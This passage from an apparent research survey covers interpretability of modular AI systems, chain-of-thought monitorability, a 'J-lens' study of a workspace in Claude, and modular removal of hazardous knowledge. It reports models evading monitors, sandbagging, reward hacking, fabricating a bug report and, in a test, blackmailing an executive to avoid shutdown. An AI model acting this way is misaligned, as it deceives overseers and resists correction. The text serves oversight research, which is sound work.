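Concept embedding models, a later design, replace each concept's single number with a vector to recover lost accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these vectors tend to amplify leakage and may make the models less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models. Researchers also disagree about how much leakage to tolerate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that designers need not eliminate all of it.

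### Programs whose steps have names

Neural module networks have named operations as well as named messages. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of pictures, such a network runs a short program that finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Each operation is a trained module whose output a person can check. The "find" module, for example, passes on a probability for every box that might contain an object.

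In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) marked the boxes that each module should have chosen in 536 examples and compared them with the modules' output. They supplied the correct programs, so any errors came from the modules. The best possible F1 was 0.89, because the network could choose only from boxes that a separate system had proposed.

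| Version of the network | Correct answers | F1 of the modules' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module that can see the picture | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that ignores overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with "find" and "filter" first trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, and each module sees only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

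The most accurate version was almost as accurate as an ordinary network without modules (71.7 per cent), but its intermediate outputs were nearly useless as an explanation. Its counting module could see the picture, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. The program's steps were named and visible, but most of the computation happened in the wrong module.

The network encoded the whole sentence before passing words to its modules, so the vector for "llamas" could also contain information about "eating". In one example, "find llamas" selected no llamas, presumably because it was restricted to llamas that were eating. Giving each module information about only its own words fixed this case.

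In a second set of experiments, the modules answered questions about written passages. Labels for some modules' outputs made the modules considerably more faithful and the final answers slightly better. Adding a catch-all module that could answer directly raised the score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful, and a bypass around a hub might do the same. Removing the sorting modules also made the remaining modules less faithful, because "find" then had to do the sorting work itself, such as picking the longest touchdown.

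Faithful modules did much better on new kinds of question about text, scoring 78.3 compared with 32.3 for less faithful ones, but they had no such advantage with pictures. Even the most faithful picture network fell well short of the maximum faithfulness score. It also did poorly on unusual objects, averaging 0.05 for finding safety pins, compared with 0.71 for dogs.

### Text from language models

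The drift that Lee and colleagues observed cannot start in a group of ready-made language models that nobody trains as a team. It is harder to tell whether a message reflects what led the sender to write it.

Developers face the same problem with the chain of thought that many single models write out before they act, which companies monitor for signs of unauthorised actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reported lower scores at most output lengths.

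According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

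OpenAI stressed that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, Astra could also have received fewer because its reasoning was harder to monitor.

These tests examined one model's own reasoning, not messages between agents. They are still relevant to a text hub because a model that can leave incriminating information out of its private notes can probably leave it out of a message. A readable log is strong evidence of what the receiver was told but weaker evidence of why the sender said it.

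Engineers may also stop using text for some of a system's reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described a looped design called recurrent depth, which leaves part of Astra's reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the original news report had caused undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the design. Pachocki also co-authored a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

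Teams of agents can make the same change by sending one another vectors instead of sentences, as in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. Vectors can keep information that would be lost in writing a sentence, but the log would then be a list of vectors. To read it, an operator would need a decoder, like the one that displayed digits in the adding system's hub, or a method such as the J-lens, which lists the words that an internal state makes a language model more likely to say. Either would show only the content it was built to detect.

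### Keeping a channel readable

The drift in Lee and colleagues' experiment happened while both the sender and the receiver were changing. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) compares training both together with training them one at a time. A teacher network had to show a student network the position of a rectangle by giving it two points. When the two trained together, the student learned to find the rectangle, but the points had no clear relation to it. When the student was first trained on random points from inside rectangles and then frozen, the teacher, trained afterwards, chose points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do.

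The gain in interpretability depended on the freezing. When the researchers gave the student the same early training but then let both networks keep learning, the points were no more interpretable than before. This favours hubs that connect frozen modules over hubs whose modules all train together, at least when people want to read the messages.

A receiver that can't adapt at all has an even stronger effect. Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, trained a network to read a row of handwritten digits and pass them to an ordinary addition program. During training, a second network imitated the program so that the effect of small changes could be estimated. The real program replaced this imitation afterwards. The first network learned to identify 98.6 per cent of the digits correctly, though training had supplied only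 the sums. A private code in which 3 meant 7 would have given wrong totals. The method requires a receiver with an exact, known function, which a language model lacks.

The capacity of the channel also limits how much hidden information it can carry. Ten yes-or-no concepts carry at most 10 bits, while ten probabilities with two decimal places can carry about 67. A 20-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could in principle carry about 312 bits, far more than most readers would take from it. These figures are only upper limits, and a low-capacity channel can still be unreadable, as Kottur and colleagues' 12-symbol vocabulary was.

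An operator can test a text channel by editing messages while the system runs. Rewording a message without changing its meaning should leave the receiver's behaviour the same, and changing one fact should change the behaviour accordingly. In the translation game, replacing "punk" with "child" would probably have made the German worse, which would have revealed the private meaning even to someone who had never seen the French.

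## Do ordinary language models form a hub without being built with one?

Most widely used language models have neither separate modules nor a designed hub. Their layers share only the wide residual stream, but training might still produce something like a hub within it. A model that answers many kinds of question would benefit from writing an intermediate result once, in a form that many later layers can use. If a hub does form, people may be able to inspect these models in some of the ways they hope to inspect modular ones.

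Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report such a structure in Claude, the language models made by their employer, Anthropic. They call it a workspace because it shares several features with the one in global workspace theory. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### Listing the words that an internal state favours

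In the theory, people can put the contents of the workspace into words. The team therefore looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose somebody slightly changes one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The numbers at the final layer will shift too, both at the same token position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for how much each final number changes per unit of change in each earlier number. For each layer ℓ, the team computed an average table:

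J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an internal state h, the team multiplied it by this table and then applied the model's own last step, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

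W is the model's output table, and norm rescales the vector. Sorting the scores ranks the words that the state inclines the model to say. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Its "words" are tokens, so some entries are fragments of words.

The averaging matters because a state can make a word more likely for reasons that apply to only one text. If a prompt says to reply "yes" whenever an animal appears, the state for "spider" will make "yes" more likely. Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages makes that effect negligible, and the word that remains is "spider".

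An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer, as if all layers used the same code. In a simplified example without the rescaling, a state has only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the output table scores "cat" by the first and "dog" by the second. The logit lens gives "cat" 88 per cent and "dog" 12 per cent. But if the later layers usually turn a pair (a, b) into (2b, a), the final numbers will be 2 and 3, and the J-lens gives "dog" 73 per cent.

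The two methods agree in a model's last layers and differ earlier on. To answer one test question with "red", the model first had to identify the planet Mars. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the logit lens produced unreadable fragments in the earlier part of that range. A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, and showed "red" almost from the start. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage because they wanted to see the intermediate steps.

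Each word has its own J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that favours saying it. There are more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of these vectors could probably build any state at all. The J-space therefore includes only the states that a few of them can build:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, where no a is negative and k is usually at most 25

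The J-space component of an ordinary state is the nearest point of this kind, and the rest of the state lies outside the J-space. The limit on k is somewhat arbitrary. The neurons that carry the J-space also carry everything else, so it has no separate group of neurons.

To test whether a word in the J-space affects the answer, the team measured how much of each of two J-lens vectors a state contained, then swapped the amounts. For example, a state with 0.8 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" would end up with 0.1 of "spider" and 0.8 of "ant", with the rest unchanged.

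### Five tests of what the J-space does

The team tested five properties that the theory associates with a workspace. The results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, unless noted otherwise.

To test report, the team asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens finds states that lead to words. A stricter test used concept vectors that the team had found without the lens, by recording the model's activity as it prepared to answer "Tell me about" each concept. The J-space component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in those vectors. Swapping that component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of each vector at the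 same strength did so in 5 per cent, and even this effect vanished when the team held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

**Deliberate modulation.** In one experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting under an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. "Orange" led the J-lens list at a range of layers, although the output contained only the painting sentence. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the list, as did "seven" at later layers. Some of this is priming, because mentioning a concept without any instruction put it in the J-space nearly as often. Priming is a harder explanation to apply to another experiment, in which the model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine that it was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a separate measure of whether the code was Python, taken from activity outside the J-space, barely moved.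 Across four properties of this kind, the instruction shifted the outside measure by about one standard deviation at most, while text that actually had the property shifted it by three to six.

**Internal reasoning.** For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, random swaps of this kind produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of cases for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", so the team also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, before the model had computed an answer.

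When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Changing 21 to 63 led the model to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while changing 42 to 63 led it to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number gave different results depending on which step it replaced, so later layers were calculating with it. This is close to the recombination that He and Wu tested for in a built-in hub. But changing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The first addition apparently happened outside the J-space and only its result appeared there, much as Hearsay-II's blackboard held its knowledge sources' conclusions but little of the work behind them.

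**Flexible generalisation.** If the J-space broadcasts a concept, one edit should change the answers to many different questions about it. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses this example, which comes from the category where swaps worked best. Over 192 swaps covering 16 kinds of question, 76 produced the right new answer, and 101 did when the team doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries, less often for months, rarely for animals and never for number words. Swaps failed more often where the original concept had been weak in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them by directions that the J-lens does not find. The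 sum above fits the first explanation, since the model had also read the 4 and the 17 in the prompt rather than computing them.

**Selectivity.** According to the theory, well-practised operations need no workspace. The team gave the model eight passages in various languages and swapped the language in the J-space, for example from Spanish to French. When asked about a Spanish passage after this swap, the model said the language was French or named Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A second experiment used the length of a line of text, which a model must track to break lines in the right place. When asked for the number of characters, the model answered 46 before a swap and 65 after it. When it continued the text instead, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and the swap did not move the line break.

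The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Across 14 tasks, performance barely dropped on those that needed only classification, comparison or finding a fact in a passage. Two-step reasoning scores fell close to zero under the heaviest ablation, and translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps held what the J-space would have held.

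Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks "automatic", but the label explains less than it seems to because they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks in a language model could be defined as those that don't need it. The theory's prediction could not fail under that definition, so the tasks they chose in advance, such as continuing a passage versus naming its language, are better evidence than the wider set of tasks.

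### Where it operates and how much it holds

The J-space behaved like a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. In earlier layers the lists were mostly noise, and in later layers they simply predicted the next word.

Because the lens produced those boundaries, they might reflect a flaw in the lens rather than a fact about the model. One experiment found a change near the lower boundary without using the lens. The team replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit…" with a blend of two names, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. In early layers, the model's internal state followed the proportions smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. When the blend was even, which country it stayed close to depended on the sentence.

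The J-space had limited capacity, though the exact figure depends on what one counts. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. Several vectors often stand for one idea, so to count ideas the team had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held about six of those already read at any moment across all its layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few, including animals the model had not yet read, so the J-space seemed to be holding the category. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

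The third feature was unusually broad connections. In the J-space's range of layers, the feed-forward networks amplified J-lens vectors up to roughly ten times as strongly as random directions, but gave the outputs of single neurons no such advantage. A few attention heads also specialised in copying J-space contents from one token position to another. When the team switched off the top 1 per cent of these heads, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 words stayed on its lists in the layers that changed most, compared with 86 per cent when it switched off equally many other heads from the same layers. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the other heads.

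The same heads mattered much more when the model had to report a concept that the team had inserted into the J-space earlier in the conversation. The model reported the concept at a rate of 0.54 normally and 0.09 without those heads. This is better evidence of a hub than the connection strengths alone, because it shows that information depends on a particular route.

### Auditing models through the J-space

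A readable hub could show people what a model is computing before it acts. In a test that earlier researchers had designed to tempt models into blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Leverage" and the fragment "black" appeared in the J-space when the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared when it read the shutdown notice. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the J-space, early in the prompt.

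The unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and fragments linked to artificial situations, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the altered runs it still refused, usually on ethical grounds. The original perfect score depended partly on the model treating the scenario as staged, so behavioural tests like this one can mislead. The altered runs are a less reliable guide to what the model would do in a real case, because removing 28 vectors may disturb more than its judgement that the scenario is staged, and the team compared these runs only with the unaltered model.

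To test whether the lens can reveal a hidden aim, the team used models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began answering an ordinary request, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers, its J-space contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". A comparison model without this training had almost none of these words in its J-space across 40 coding prompts.

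The words also appeared in an earlier version of the cheating model, which had been trained on documents describing such cheats but had not yet practised them. The words may therefore partly reflect that recent training material, as well as what the model was disposed to do. Later safety training reduced the words but did not eliminate them, consistent with its partial effect on the model's behaviour.

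Another model had learned to exploit the biases of the automated graders used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space at the start of answers, even to questions such as 17 times 23. They never appeared in the comparison model's J-space, and the logit lens did not show them in the misbehaving model. However, the team knew which two words to count, while an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

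The J-lens did moderately well as a tool for an automated investigator, a language model that judged 18 claims about what another model had been computing in six transcripts. With J-lens lists, the investigator did about as well on four of the transcripts as it did with a natural-language autoencoder, a far more resource-intensive method that trains a pair of models to describe internal states in sentences. It did worse on the other two. In one of those, the audited model was given a formula that rewarded even numbers, was asked for an odd number and answered 42. The lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator called suggestive but far from conclusive. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, because its descriptions had helped to establish which claims were true.

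Even a word that appears clearly in the J-space may not predict the model's behaviour. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, suggesting that the model would object, yet it argued for the forced choice in 88 per cent of cases.

Training a model as an assistant also changes whose reactions the words in the J-space describe. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain had gone, "dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared while the finished model was still processing the message. Before this training, the words at the same point were about the user's pain, and the J-space seems to have followed the text without favouring the assistant's point of view.

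### Training what a model would say

If silent reasoning uses the same internal states as speech, teaching a model what to say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with counterfactual reflection training.

1. They collected 10,000 unfinished tasks, cut off at random points. In some, the model had already done something undesirable, such as silencing a failing software test by replacing the code that saved a form with a line that did nothing but return "False".
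2. At each cut they added a question asking the model to pause and reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do.
3. The model wrote a reflection with the help of 20 principles sampled from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. The training did not grade how the model carried out the task itself.

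In the two tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it never wrote a reflection. The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The model had to continue each transcript by giving a progress report. The second test used 100 short role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as playing down safety problems. A language model graded the answers from 0 for openly honest to 1 for fully deceptive.

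After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the J-space during these tests. The team removed the J-lens vectors for such words (176 in one test and 63 in the other) from both the model before reflection training and the model after it.

| Test | Before training | Before, words removed | After training | After, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the made-up bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
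| Role-play with a hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, removing the words undid nearly all the improvement and did not harm the original model, which is good evidence that the training worked through the J-space. In the role-plays, the removal made the original model more deceptive too. With the words removed from both models, the trained one still scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 before. About three-quarters of that improvement therefore seems to have depended on something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest contents outside their word list, or changes that the lens does not capture.

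The link between speech and the J-space also suggests a risk that this experiment did not test. Training a model never to talk about deception might remove the related words from its J-space without changing its other behaviour. An auditor would then find fewer worrying words there, even though the model was no safer.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into text that a model reads, appears as two separate entries that a person has to combine. "Photosynthesis" appears, at best, as "phot". The team tried two extensions. The first builds a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including long ones. It found multi-token concepts that the J-lens missed but, like the tuned lens, sometimes jumped ahead to the answer. The second trains extra models to propose whole phrases, which takes much more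 computation.

A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about anatomy or a story about eight spiders. The researchers could make no sense of some lists and don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise. They also can't yet explain what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

They list clear differences between Claude and the architecture in the theory. Claude has no obviously separable processors that compete for entry, though they did not look for any. In one pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the broadcast cannot return to the part that produced it. In Shanahan's robot and the trainable hubs, it can. They found some competition but can't say whether it resembles the sudden all-or-nothing entry that the theory describes in brains.

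The main limit for monitoring is that much of the computation happens outside the J-space. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might run without the J-space, as line breaking does. Similarly, the workspace in the simulated Stroop network became inactive once the network had practised the task. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend using the J-lens to flag transcripts for human review, and do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

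### Invited replies and replications

Anthropic asked outside experts to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache helped develop the brain theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. They point out that the separation between a workspace and everything else appeared without anyone designing it or training for it. They think the J-space meets one of their two criteria for machine consciousness, making information available throughout a system, and shows early signs of the other, self-monitoring. Others dispute these criteria, but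 their objections also apply to the J-space as a hub.

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache asked for proof that contents enter the J-space suddenly and by competition. They proposed showing a model images of varying contrast and asking it to hold two things in mind at once. Gurnee's team, which was still revising its paper, added related experiments, including the blended country names. The results on competition were mixed. When the model had to concentrate on two unrelated concepts, the concepts shared token positions about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a sum shared them much less often, at a rate of 0.09 compared with 0.29 by chance. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests limited capacity but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those of people, whose working memory usually holds three or four items. They suspect that the figure of 25 counts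 several facets of the same idea.

They also stress that the brain keeps information in its workspace through loops between areas, which a transformer lacks. Depth may partly substitute for loops, since successive layers can carry out successive steps. A model also reads its own output back, so it can continue a line of reasoning over many tokens. A chain of steps too long for the layers has to pass through written text, where people can read it, which helps oversight. Looped designs, such as the one OpenAI has used to a limited extent in Astra, would weaken this constraint.

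Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI, wrote another of the replies. Butlin and Long led a 2023 survey that turned several theories of consciousness into lists of properties to look for in machines. Gurnee and colleagues present the J-space as a concrete place to check for some of those properties.

The remaining reply matters most for the reliability of the evidence because it reports an independent replication. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters. Anthropic has released code for the method, and the Neuronpedia website lets people try the lens on open models.

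Some earlier work by other groups gives similar evidence. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the hidden middle step of a two-step question, then changed the answer by editing that step. In models that handle both images and text, other researchers found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control which part of a picture the model attends to and which part it reports looking at. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that these heads play a similar role to the heads that copy J-space contents. They also expect that image-producing models could develop a visual part of the workspace, which a list of words would miss.

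### An inspectable hub in a monolithic network

The J-space weakens one argument for building modular systems, that they give people a place to read intermediate results. A large ordinary model may already have such a place, with no redesign or loss of accuracy. Its contents are easier to read than those of most trained hubs, since the J-lens translates them into words without extra training. The contents probably take this form because a language model eventually has to turn its computations into words, so a shared code close to its vocabulary saves later layers some translation.

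The model lacks the other things that modules are supposed to provide. The J-space has no list of senders, so an observer who sees "fraud" there cannot tell which part of the network wrote it. The experiments also do not show that the rest of the model divides into parts with jobs that people could name, test or replace.

Language models can also use pathways outside the J-space. He and Wu could calculate how well AFGW could perform without its hub, but nobody can do this for the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in activity and shares a residual stream with everything else. Ablation shows that some tasks currently need the J-space, but it cannot guarantee that they will still need it after further training, or that a task which seems to use it cannot be done another way.

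The two approaches could be combined in a team of language-model agents, where a J-lens for each agent could show part of what the shared log omits. If an agent recommended a transaction while "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space, an operator would have reason to look more closely. The operator would need access to each agent's internal states, which companies that sell language models as an online service do not normally provide.

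## Do modules and a hub make a system easier to control?

An operator who finds "fraud" in an agent's internal state still needs a way to act on it. Modular designs seem to offer several. The operator could remove or replace the part that holds a dangerous ability. They could log, gate or veto messages at the hub. They could check each part separately and infer that the whole system is safe. Most of the experiments concern removal.

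### Choosing where a network stores an ability

Deleting a module removes an ability only if the network stores that ability there and nowhere else. Modules seldom divide work this cleanly when training doesn't constrain them, and the experts in a mixture-of-experts model often handle several unrelated subjects. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues chose where the network would store an ability before training it, then let a training example change only the part of the network they had assigned to it.

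Training works backwards from the error and calculates a gradient for each unit, which is how much the error would change if the unit's output changed slightly. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a weight, α, on each connection:

routed gradient at v = the sum over all units u that read v of α × (routed gradient at u) × (change in u per unit change in v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose only one unit reads v, its routed gradient is 0.5, and its output changes by 2 for each increase of 1 in v. The gradient at v is then 1 when α is 1, and 0 when α is 0. When α is 0, v still contributes to the prediction, but training on the example doesn't change the parameters that produce v.

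Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories. They added spare neurons, directed learning from stories about forests and trees towards them, and deleted those neurons after training. When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the most lasting removal. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering, but made the model somewhat worse on other stories.

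The proposed explanation for the advantage is an effect called absorption. Once the spare neurons have learned something about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about forests.

In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words and fragments linked to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had clearly been using them for general text too. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and retrained it on two biology examples. Some of the removal lasted, since the error ended 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it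 on ordinary text.

The method can also separate behaviours. In a small grid world, researchers wanted an agent to reach a diamond and not a ghost. They could check which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were under observation. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid observed ghosts and seek out nearby unobserved ones. Cloud and colleagues used the checked episodes to route learning about diamonds to one expert and learning about ghosts to another, then switched off the ghost expert. With 5 per cent of squares under observation, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. The method depends on the agent still behaving sensibly with a part missing, which Cloud and colleagues don't expect to hold in general.

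### Removal compared with never learning

An alternative is to filter dangerous text out of the training data. Dangerous abilities are hard to add later to a model that never saw the text, but filtering requires accurate labels, and developers must train a separate model for each set of permitted abilities.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved on the original method and tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Articles labeled as biology could change only these parts. For some of the other articles, they set the reserved parts to zero so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

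After deletion, the model was worse at biology than models that had learned from filtered data, at any given level of general performance. The cost was equivalent to losing 5 to 6 per cent of the training computation. The researchers then measured how much biology text the model needed to regain the performance of an unfiltered model:

| Way of removing biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
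|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved parts | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject after deletion took two-thirds as much text as learning it the first time. This model may resist relearning partly because its general performance is slightly worse. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, its advantage over the weaker filter disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

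They also measured how much of the knowledge they wanted to remove leaks into the rest of the network when some labels are missing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones.

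Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made the removable parts into separate modules, so that one training run could serve users with different permissions. Each layer has a large core that is always on and a small module for each sensitive domain:

output = core(input) + the sum over all domains i of mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the user may have ability i and 0 if not. A vaccine laboratory could receive the virology module while the public version runs without it. The main model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. Text from each domain always trained that domain's module and also changed the core about half the time. Changing the core more often improves the model's knowledge of the domain but weakens the separation.

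Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same prediction error. If a model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps, its ratio for virology is 0.6. In a test with children's stories, the ratio for one forgotten topic was 0.61 after its module was removed and 0.65 after filtering. Topics the model was meant to keep averaged 0.95 and 0.96, respectively. Ratios for forgotten topics don't fall to zero because much of the ability to predict any text comes from knowing ordinary language.

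On the real domains, deletion worked nearly as well as filtering and took a fifth as much training. When half the training data had no labels, models scored 0.60 on the forgotten domains with modules and 0.85 with filtering. The pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the largest model's score on the retained domain didn't fit the trend, which the researchers attribute to its training settings. They used only about half a million tokens per domain when they tried to restore the forgotten abilities, and they expect an attacker with more resources to recover more. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

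### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Once a model is trained, its developers can no longer choose where it learns things. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts in three existing mixture-of-experts models. They first identified the experts that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text. For example, an expert that received 12 per cent of hazardous tokens and 1 per cent of general tokens would be a better candidate than one that received 30 per cent of hazardous tokens and 28 per cent of general tokens.

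The researchers copied the eight best candidate experts in each layer, weakened the originals and continued training. Hazardous text could change only the copies, while general text ran without them and changed only the originals. Extra penalties pushed the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The researchers then deleted the copies and applied a light round of ordinary unlearning to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

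The table shows multiple-choice scores for one of the models, Qwen3.5, when the target was biology. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Clean-up of the original model only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
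| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Clean-up only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Deletion and clean-up, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
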